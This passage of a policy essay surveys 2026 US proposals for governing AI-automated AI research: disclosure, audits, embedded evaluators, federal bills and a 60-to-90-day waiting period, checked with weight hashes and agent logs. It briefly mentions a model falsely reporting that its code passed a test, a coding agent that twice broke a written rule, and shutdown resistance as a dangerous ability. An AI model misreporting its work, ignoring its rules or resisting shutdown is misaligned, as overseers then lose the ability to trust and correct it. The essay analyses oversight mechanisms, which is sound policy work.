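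| Diplomacy | The United States works on shared guidelines with China and with other countries' AI institutes |

The institute recommends less on transparency than Chan and colleagues do. It wants companies to publish how much computing power they use for experiments designed by AI, how often people review AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. But it opposes a legal duty to publish these figures, and would require disclosure only about risk management. Companies could therefore choose whether to publish the most useful measurements, and the institute itself observes that they now disclose little or none of this information.

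The verification measures are for agreements between companies or countries that don't trust each other. A meter at a data centre could record how much power the chips draw, which gives clues about whether they are training a model or serving customers. An inspector could rerun a small sample of the computations to check the operator's reported results. None of this technology is mature, and the institute estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on it. The institute therefore proposes a contest in which teams receive small computing clusters, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat.

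The measures on China are meant to gain time. The institute estimates that the United States has about 10 times as much AI computing power as China and that its models are about eight months ahead. Tighter controls could raise the computing advantage to more than 100 times and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones could add about seven more months, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years, which would let American companies devote more of their computing power to safety.

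But a lead over China doesn't stop American companies from racing each other. Anthropic has promised to delay a dangerous model when it is clearly ahead of every competitor. It would not be clearly ahead if OpenAI or Google were only a month behind, however far back the Chinese companies were.

### Three recommendations in a slow world and a fast one

Whether the measures are low-regret depends on how they turn out if AI progress is slow and if it is fast. For the slow case, Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. For the fast case, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

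**Funding CAISI.** The institute wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184. If automated research advances slowly, the government still gets a competent laboratory for testing whether models help people hack computers or make biological weapons. If it advances quickly, CAISI would be the part of government most likely to notice, especially if some of its staff worked inside the companies, as the institute recommends. The institute expects that managing a real acceleration would take substantially more money. Congress would have little reason to regret the funding in either case, but in the fast case much of its value depends on providing it early, because new staff need time to learn the work.

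**Hardware for testing verification.** A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. In the slow case, the benefits are modest. Companies could use the technology to prove, for instance, that they don't train models on dangerous virology data, but they may have little reason to. In the fast case, the technology could be extremely valuable. The institute thinks that without it, governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut down whole data centres, so pacing might in practice mean a pause. This recommendation is more like insurance than an investment, and it passes the test mainly because its cost is low.

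**Electricity and data centres.** The institute wants Congress to speed up permits for power lines and create industrial zones for data centres in communities that agree to host them. The plan includes a fund, financed by the largest computing companies, that could raise $15 billion to $25 billion over five years. Even if automated research is slow, better power lines would be useful and more data centres would provide more AI for customers. However, neighbours bear some of the costs, and most Americans in a recent Gallup poll opposed having an AI data centre in their area.

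Building more data centres is much riskier in the fast case. They could run more AI researchers, and in the model above, doubling the number of researchers would make software progress about 2.6 times as fast. The institute argues that a stronger position gives the United States more leverage in negotiations, and that companies could use the extra computing power for safety. Both are possible, but only if somebody has set the thresholds and the companies respect them. New power lines also take about ten years to plan and build, so they might come too late to help if progress accelerates quickly.

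The third recommendation passes because the institute judges measures only by how much regret they would cause if the risks prove unlikely. A measure can pass this test and still make the outcome worse if the risks are real. A stricter test would require a measure to do no harm in either case, and would probably make support for new data centres conditional on rules about how companies use them for research.

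### OpenAI's plan for a single national law

OpenAI published its own advice, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. The paper reports "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, meaning that AI is speeding up AI development. This is the "prosaic" sense of the term, so the claim is compatible with OpenAI's statement in November that fully autonomous RSI isn't happening.

The company calls RSI potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade and asks CAISI to treat it as urgent. It proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent, give it proper funding and have its director report to a cabinet-level official. CAISI would then have two ways to examine frontier developers:

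- **Evaluation before release.** The most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before the public could use them. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.
- **Regular assessments.** Outside organisations certified by CAISI would periodically examine the developers themselves. They would start with progress towards RSI, powerful models in internal use, and how well companies monitor them.

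The regular assessments matter more for self-improvement because they don't depend on a release. A company that kept its best model for its own research would still have to give the assessors access. Here OpenAI goes further than the Institute for Progress, which would leave most such information to voluntary disclosure. But developers would share only "appropriate" measurements of RSI with CAISI, and OpenAI doesn't say who decides what is appropriate.

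The evaluation before release is weaker than it looks, because if Congress gave CAISI too few staff to meet its deadlines, companies could satisfy the law by waiting for those deadlines to pass. OpenAI wants CAISI to build up its expertise before the duty begins, which would make this less likely.

Once the federal law was in place, OpenAI's plan would also have Congress override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate areas such as child protection, electricity and education. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism" because states develop the rules first and Congress then adopts them nationally.

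A single federal law would spare companies from writing several versions of the same report, and a federal body has access to classified intelligence that a state office lacks. But the federal law could cover less than the state laws do. OpenAI describes the state laws as a foundation to build on, yet its proposal on incidents refers to "deployed models" without specifying whether this includes internal use. The California and New York laws cover some critical incidents that involve internal use, though the Institute for Progress finds that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. If Congress copied OpenAI's wording and overrode the state laws, companies might not have to report any incident with a model they used only internally, and no state could pass a stricter rule.

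### Dean Ball's case for disclosure and checking

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, makes the fullest argument for going no further than disclosure and outside checks. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 5 February 2026), he predicted that developers' effective workforces would grow to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, most of them AI, with the growth happening almost entirely out of public view.

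A week later, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he opposed having governments set detailed safety standards for now. He doubted that officials could write standards that improved on what the companies already did, and he expected better AI to change both what standards could achieve and what people would want from them. He preferred laws like SB 53, which let a company choose its safeguards but require it to disclose them.

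Ball argued that those laws lack a way to find out whether the disclosures are true. He compared this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without having auditors to check them. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.3-Codex model that month, the organisation The Midas Project claimed within 24 hours that the company had broken SB 53. Ball took no position on the claim, but said people were left to argue about it online because no trusted body existed to settle it.

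He wants private organisations, under federal oversight, to verify that developers keep their public promises on safety. This might not need a new law, since an insurer could make verification a condition of covering a developer. He also says verification could fail if the industry captures the organisations that check it, if new companies can't afford them, or if the checks become box-ticking.

Financial auditors check a company against accepted accounting principles, which a private body writes under a federal regulator's supervision. AI developers have no equivalent, so an auditor could only check each one against its own framework, and a company with a vague framework would pass most easily. Until common standards exist, Ball's system would be much better at detecting that a company has broken its commitments than that its commitments are too weak. He expects verification organisations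 to help write those standards over time.

In November, after METR's study, Ball returned to the subject in Hyperdimensional and warned about what governments might ban. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways, which are both examples of weak recursion. He thinks strong recursion has never happened. Weak recursion includes both AI as a research tool and AI that does most of the research under human direction, while strong recursion is full RSI.

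Ball would support laws to keep people in practical control of AI development. But he worries that fear of strong recursion will lead to laws against the weak kind, which is how most technologies improve. He thinks part of the climate movement similarly moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. A broad ban could hold back medicine and make AI less safe, because every frontier developer uses AI to monitor its agents, strengthen its security and study alignment.

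The distinction between weak and strong recursion is useful for anyone drafting a law, because a ban on "using AI to develop AI" would cover even a program that finds spelling mistakes in training data. But it is hard to tell in practice where one kind ends and the other begins. Ball wants people to be in control "not just in name but in actual fact", and if a company's staff approve work they no longer follow, its recursion is formally weak but actually close to strong.

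Ball accepts that even weak recursion could, within about a year, bring the fastest rise in capabilities so far and make the best systems significantly riskier. He would therefore require the largest companies to accept embedded evaluators, disclose worrying incidents even if nobody was harmed, maintain strong security and undergo audits.

His employer would benefit if governments went no further than this. His position probably doesn't come from his new job, since he had already argued for disclosure and verification in February, when he listed no tie to OpenAI. He did, however, advise several organisations in the field at the time and hold a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

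### The reply from those who want binding limits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think disclosure is far too little. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI with dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A company that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

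Sanders's office argues that companies have said they would stop if their models became too dangerous, but have done nothing meaningful to back that up. The record partly supports this claim. In February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but in September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. An outside auditor could report that a company is taking a grave risk but couldn't make it stop.

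Some of the companies' staff agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that people shouldn't be playing such games.

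A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Ball's February essay that AI was then speeding up research by less than 50% overall, and that an intelligence explosion would begin around the time of full automation. This fits Ball's distinction quite well. But if it is right, a government that waits for strong recursion before passing a law will have very little time left. It therefore needs at least the legal power to stop a company beforehand.

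A pause on all advanced AI would sacrifice a great deal to get that power. It would stop medical research as well as dangerous research, and it would fail most of the Institute for Progress's criteria. The bill also defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so after the pause a company might still hand its research over to AI that fell short of that definition, unless the new agency made a rule against it.

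### What the White House has done

President Trump signed his main order on advanced AI on the same day that OpenAI published its blueprint. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

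The order doesn't mention self-improvement or automated research. Its 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, so it would never begin for a model that a company used only to build its successors. A developer could ask the government to assess a model still under development, but wouldn't have to.

The public also couldn't see how the arrangement worked. Officials had until the start of August to design it, but on 9 September a coalition was still asking Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

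On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
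2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company could choose its own. The quoted terms don't mention self-improvement, but they cover training as well as deployment, which includes some internal work that the June order misses. A company could therefore have its auditor examine automated research, but it could comply without doing so.

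The name of the accord reflects another order that Trump signed that day, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. This makes the debate harder to follow, because Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, by which he means machines at or above the human level, while the administration now uses nearly the same word for AI of any kind. The order also required a proposed federal definition within 60 days, by late November.

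Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces Trump's announcement, which gives the force no tasks concerning self-improvement. The force has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the period began with the announcement, its report is due around the start of February 2027.

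RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the force, at its first meeting in mid-October, asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and ...". The advisers could include self-improvement in the third area, but nobody has told them to.

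### Bills that name automated research

Members of Congress have been more direct than the White House. In August, George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which is entirely about automated AI research. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, the bill would have CAISI track how well AI can do AI research by itself and require it to test for this ability in its pre-release evaluations. Evaluators could also ask a developer how much of its AI-assisted work nobody had reviewed, and how it arrived at that figure.

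That last number would be very useful because it measures oversight as well as speed. If AI wrote 80% of a company's code in both January and June, but the share that no person had reviewed rose from 10% to 50%, the usual figure would not change. However, Harrigan's office stressed that the evaluations would remain voluntary, so a company with an embarrassing number could decline to take part.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would make reports compulsory. The Institute for Progress quotes the bill as covering an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Companies tell their agents to do research, so a lawyer might argue that everything the agents achieve is prompted, and that the clause covers only a model that starts improving AI without being told to. Without the words "when unprompted", the clause would probably already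 apply to the leading developers' best models.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closest to a middle way between Ball and Sanders. It would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new official would license independent organisations to assess the companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

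This would give the government an emergency power, which disclosure alone does not, without a general pause. But "imminent" is a high bar for automated research, where the danger builds gradually and each month may look much like the one before. The power also depends on one official's judgement, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use this sort of discretion to favour one company.

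| Text | What would set it in motion | Does it mention AI that does AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A planned release of a model with advanced hacking ability, if the developer takes part | No |
| White House accord | Training or deploying a frontier model, if the company keeps its word | Not in the quoted terms |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | A federal evaluation that the developer has agreed to | Yes, it is the bill's subject |
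| AI Incident Reporting Act | Among other things, a model that shows "unprompted" ability to speed up or automate AI research | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Regular reports, critical incidents, or an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Not in the published descriptions, but it covers internal use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Its enactment, which starts the pause | Not in the published descriptions |

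Two other bills deal with controlling AI systems in general. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their advanced systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, for ways to find and control AI agents.

Any of these bills that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* urges Congress to handle automated research through one committee with members from both chambers. This could save time, since AI otherwise falls to many committees with overlapping responsibilities.

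For the same reason, some of the people who would have to give up power don't like the idea. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule one out. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the vote for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports one.

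## The proposed waiting period between AI generations

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for a law requiring frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily adopting a 14-day waiting period. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that the proposal has no bill text, sponsor or committee yet.

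### From an employees' letter to a speed limit

In July's open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier developers asked for help building the means to slow automated AI research. Having those means doesn't commit a company to using them, which may be one reason people at competing companies could sign the same letter.

Amodei (2026) took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

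Amodei saw little sense in the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the problems that researchers need to solve, and Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. A useful way to judge the waiting period is by whether it would gain that much time.

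The September plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately. The limits required the participation of other companies and probably the government, since some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.

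### Five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for federal legislation. The details below come partly from the passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and partly from *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
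2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, mainly for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and threats to national security. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can judge whether its safeguards are adequate and work as described.
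4. **A speed limit to prevent full RSI.** This is the waiting period.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A government agency sets capability thresholds and can block models that cross them without matching safeguards.

Principles 1 and 2 would apply even to models that a company never sells, which many existing rules don't clearly cover. Principle 5 resembles the conditional pacing that the Institute for Progress proposed in August, but it includes a power to block instead of the incentives the institute suggested.

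Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Under OpenAI's June plan, Congress would override state laws on the same risks, and Anthropic had recently been lobbying for something similar. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic was pitching in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise the language on state laws.

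### What delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, greatly speed up economic growth and reduce poverty. The medical benefits matter to him personally. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago.

This is one of his reasons for rejecting a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He also doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

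A waiting period harms patients much less than a pause because it restricts only one use of a new model. During the 60 days, a hospital or drug company could still use the model if the developer had released it. The harm would come from delays to later models. If the law delayed superintelligence by four months, any treatment that only superintelligence could find would also be delayed by about four months.

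### How the waiting period would work

Suppose a company uses a model called B for its research and finishes training a much more capable model, C, on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule:

1. The company, or the agency that supervises it, determines that C is covered. Amodei's proposed law applies to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities".
2. The clock starts on 1 March, when training ends.
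3. Until 30 April, the company may not use C to make future frontier models more capable. It can't have C invent training methods, write the training code for model D or generate D's data. It can have B do all of this.
4. Staff study C in the meantime, and can use it for safety research.
5. On 30 April, C joins the research on D, unless the agency has lengthened the wait.

Anthropic's proposed wait is similar but shorter. Its pledge, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers the first 14 days after training for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. In the example, C could start work on D on 15 March. Amodei calls this an experiment. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei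 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the speed of the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period ensures that people have some time with each new model before it affects the next one. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum that runs from routine efficiency gains to full RSI, and the rule doesn't require anyone to find the point on that spectrum where research becomes dangerous.

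Several terms would still need definitions. A company could release improvements in many small steps, none "significantly" better than the last. Developers also often keep training a model after its main training run, so they could dispute when training ended.

The exemption for safety work is harder to define. Suppose engineers ask C to find out why an earlier model falsely reports that its code has passed a test. Fixing this would make the model both more honest and better at programming. If the exemption covers such work, a company could do much of its capabilities research and call it safety work. If it doesn't, the rule would slow some of the safety work that the waiting period is meant to allow time for.

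In a LessWrong forum post from the same month, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a broader restriction that avoids some of these problems. Until the wait is over, a company should use a new model internally only for safety testing. This leaves much less room to argue about the purpose of a task, but it would also stop staff from using the model to strengthen the company's security or do other safety research. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and a newly trained one could counter it.

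The LessWrong proposal also deals with small steps, because it compares each new version with the last model that completed a wait.

### Checking that a company has waited

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it had kept its promise. Amodei says an evaluator could judge whether a task counts as safety work, but according to the post he doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. The post compares the promise to the written rules its author gives to coding agents. One agent twice broke a rule written in capitals.

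To check compliance, an inspector would have to know when the model existed, which jobs used it and what those jobs were for. annawang's proposal would establish the date with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The company sends the hash to an auditor, which starts the waiting period. Changing the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can later confirm which version the company filed without holding a copy of the model.

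A company would gain nothing by filing late, because it couldn't use the model until the wait was over. It could keep training the model during the wait, but the new version would have a different hash and need its own wait. This requirement would burden a company that retrains its internal models every day, but it would also solve a problem with the state laws, under which a model can change many times between two quarterly reports.

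Because a hash doesn't show what the company did with the model, an inspector would also need logs from the computers that run the company's agents, showing which version did each job. If the logs were complete, comparing them with the filed hashes would reveal any job that used a model too early. An embedded evaluator could check that they were complete by asking staff about their work and looking for agents missing from the logs.

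Determining the purpose of a job takes more judgement. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August, and gave six METR employees access to its internal systems in October. Six people could examine only a small sample of the agents' tasks, but they could concentrate on tasks that staff had labelled as safety work and that used large amounts of computing power or changed the training code for the next model.

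Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help to assess both its training process and its finished models. He also admits that a company's own reports are no substitute. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

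Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says it has turned out weaker in practice, because companies have intellectual property to protect and aren't giving evaluators the full access of an employee. This matters less for the waiting period than it did for METR's study, because an evaluator can confirm that a model did no capabilities research before 15 March without publishing anything about the company's methods.

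### From 360 days to 126

The simplest way to estimate the total delay is to multiply the wait by the number of generations. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assumes that it will take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of RSI to an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, six of 60 days to 360, and six of 90 days to 540.

These totals are upper limits for six generations because they assume no progress during the wait, but the company would continue its research with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delays are shorter than the totals because the best model already in use is only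 slightly behind the new one.

A small calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast with C as with B. In 60 days, B does work that C would have done in 40 days, so the company loses 20 days, not 60. In general,

days lost per wait = length of the wait × (1 − 1/g),

where g is how many times faster research goes with the new model. Over six generations:

| Speed of research with each new model | Six 14-day waits | Six 60-day waits |
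|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 14 days | 60 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 28 days | 120 days |
| 2 times as fast | 42 days | 180 days |
| All research stops during the wait | 84 days | 360 days |

Both of Gould and Bostock's results fall between the rows for 1.5 and 2. The comparison is rough because their model doesn't divide progress into six equal generations.

The calculation also assumes that each wait ends before the next model is ready. If models arrive every 180 days, a 60-day wait leaves the company's agents one generation behind for a third of the time. If they arrive every 30 days, the agents are always two generations behind. The wait therefore has the greatest effect when progress is fastest, as Amodei's comparison with a control rod implies.

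Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay two earlier milestones: full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about 2 weeks and 4 weeks. These are medians from very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland's figures fit well with Gould and Bostock's but don't confirm them, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

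Two assumptions behind that modelling are especially important. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that computing power in the AI Futures model grows by about 180% a year, however fast or slowly AI progresses. The model also assumes that AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, improves quickly. ronbodkin's own version separates predicting which results will hold up at a larger scale, a skill on which AI gets rapid feedback, from recognising valuable results, which is much harder to measure. If the second skill improves only a sixth as fast, AI that surpasses top experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027.

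That single assumption moves the date by 20 months, about five times as much as a 60-day wait does in Gould and Bostock's estimate. A government can't know in advance whether the rule will cause a delay of 126 days or some quite different number. But the estimates are good evidence that a 60-day wait causes a delay of much less than 360 days, and much less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. At the same rate (2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting), a full year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait might need to be longer, because the 60-day wait added less delay per day than the 14-day one.

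### The argument for a longer wait, or a full stop

Häggström finds the 14-day waiting period so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 50. After reading the November essay, he thinks an offer to slow down to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness.

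Mowshowitz also supports stopping unilaterally, and objects to the essay's reasoning as much as to its proposals. Amodei claims people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such AI safely, or would notice in time if it couldn't. This gap matters because a 60-day rule might be enough if researchers need four months to solve the remaining problems, but would make little difference if they need ten years.

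Lifland expects them to need many years. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume slowly if the negotiations failed. It would also rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models that cross a threshold without adequate safeguards. Still, Lifland calls waiting periods promising and thinks even the 14-day version is useful practice.

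Amodei responds to demands for a unilateral stop by arguing that a company that falls behind loses its influence. He thinks a leading company can get its competitors to adopt better safety practices, partly because they want to hire the same people. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Gould and Bostock's figures applied to one company acting alone, a 60-day wait would set it back about four months, possibly its whole lead, while a 14-day wait would set it back five weeks. That difference helps explain why Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait itself but asked for a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

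This is a reasonable case for a law that applies to everyone, but it doesn't show that 60 to 90 days is long enough. The proposal leaves that decision to an agency, which could increase the wait "substantially". The agency could start with a wait that companies can tolerate and lengthen it if each new model turned out to be harder to understand than the last. But it would have to decide quickly, because if progress were accelerating, several generations of models could appear during a year of hearings on a longer wait.

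### Whether China would take the lead

A federal law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. If the United States gave up four months and China didn't slow down, a six-month lead would shrink to two months.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would probably slow down too. Chinese developers are now about seven months behind on released models, and the article adds two months because American companies hold back their best models for longer. But the gap would be larger if they couldn't learn from American work. The article cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a 13-month lead. China recovers about half of that lead through distillation, in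 which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

Chinese companies also benefit from waiting. They can often buy the same training data as American companies for much less a few months later, and they can copy methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of this benefit. The article concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI for research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

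This is a good reply to the objection to a delay of about four months. It is weaker for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, because a two-year delay would exceed even the 13-month lead. Amodei would therefore keep export controls on chips and also seek cooperation with China. Lifland thinks a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, so he worries less about losing it.

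### Who gains, and who controls the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules like Amodei's let the largest companies set the conditions for joining them. Tech Trenches makes the same point by comparing what companies can afford. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November, can easily pay for government tests, an embedded evaluator and a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company trying to catch up would face the same costs with much less money.

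The objection applies more to the tests and evaluators than to the waiting period. If the law covers only models with significantly greater capabilities than any existing model, a newcomer that is still catching up wouldn't have to wait. The leader would, which would give its rivals more time. If the law instead compared each model with the same company's previous one, as annawang's proposal does, a newcomer could have to wait even though its best model was far behind Anthropic's, unless it fell below the proposal's minimum level of capability.

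Le Pogam's main concern is the regulator, which he sees as the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI follow human intentions and none on the officials who could switch it off. This is a little unfair, because Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgements about which models to block are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

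A fixed wait gives officials less discretion than a power to block individual models, because the end of training determines the date, but the agency's power to lengthen the wait restores some of that discretion. If the agency could add 60 days for one company and none for another, it could decide who leads the industry, which is the kind of abuse Chan and colleagues warned about. A law could reduce this danger by requiring the same wait for every company and a published reason for any change.

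### What the companies did in 2026

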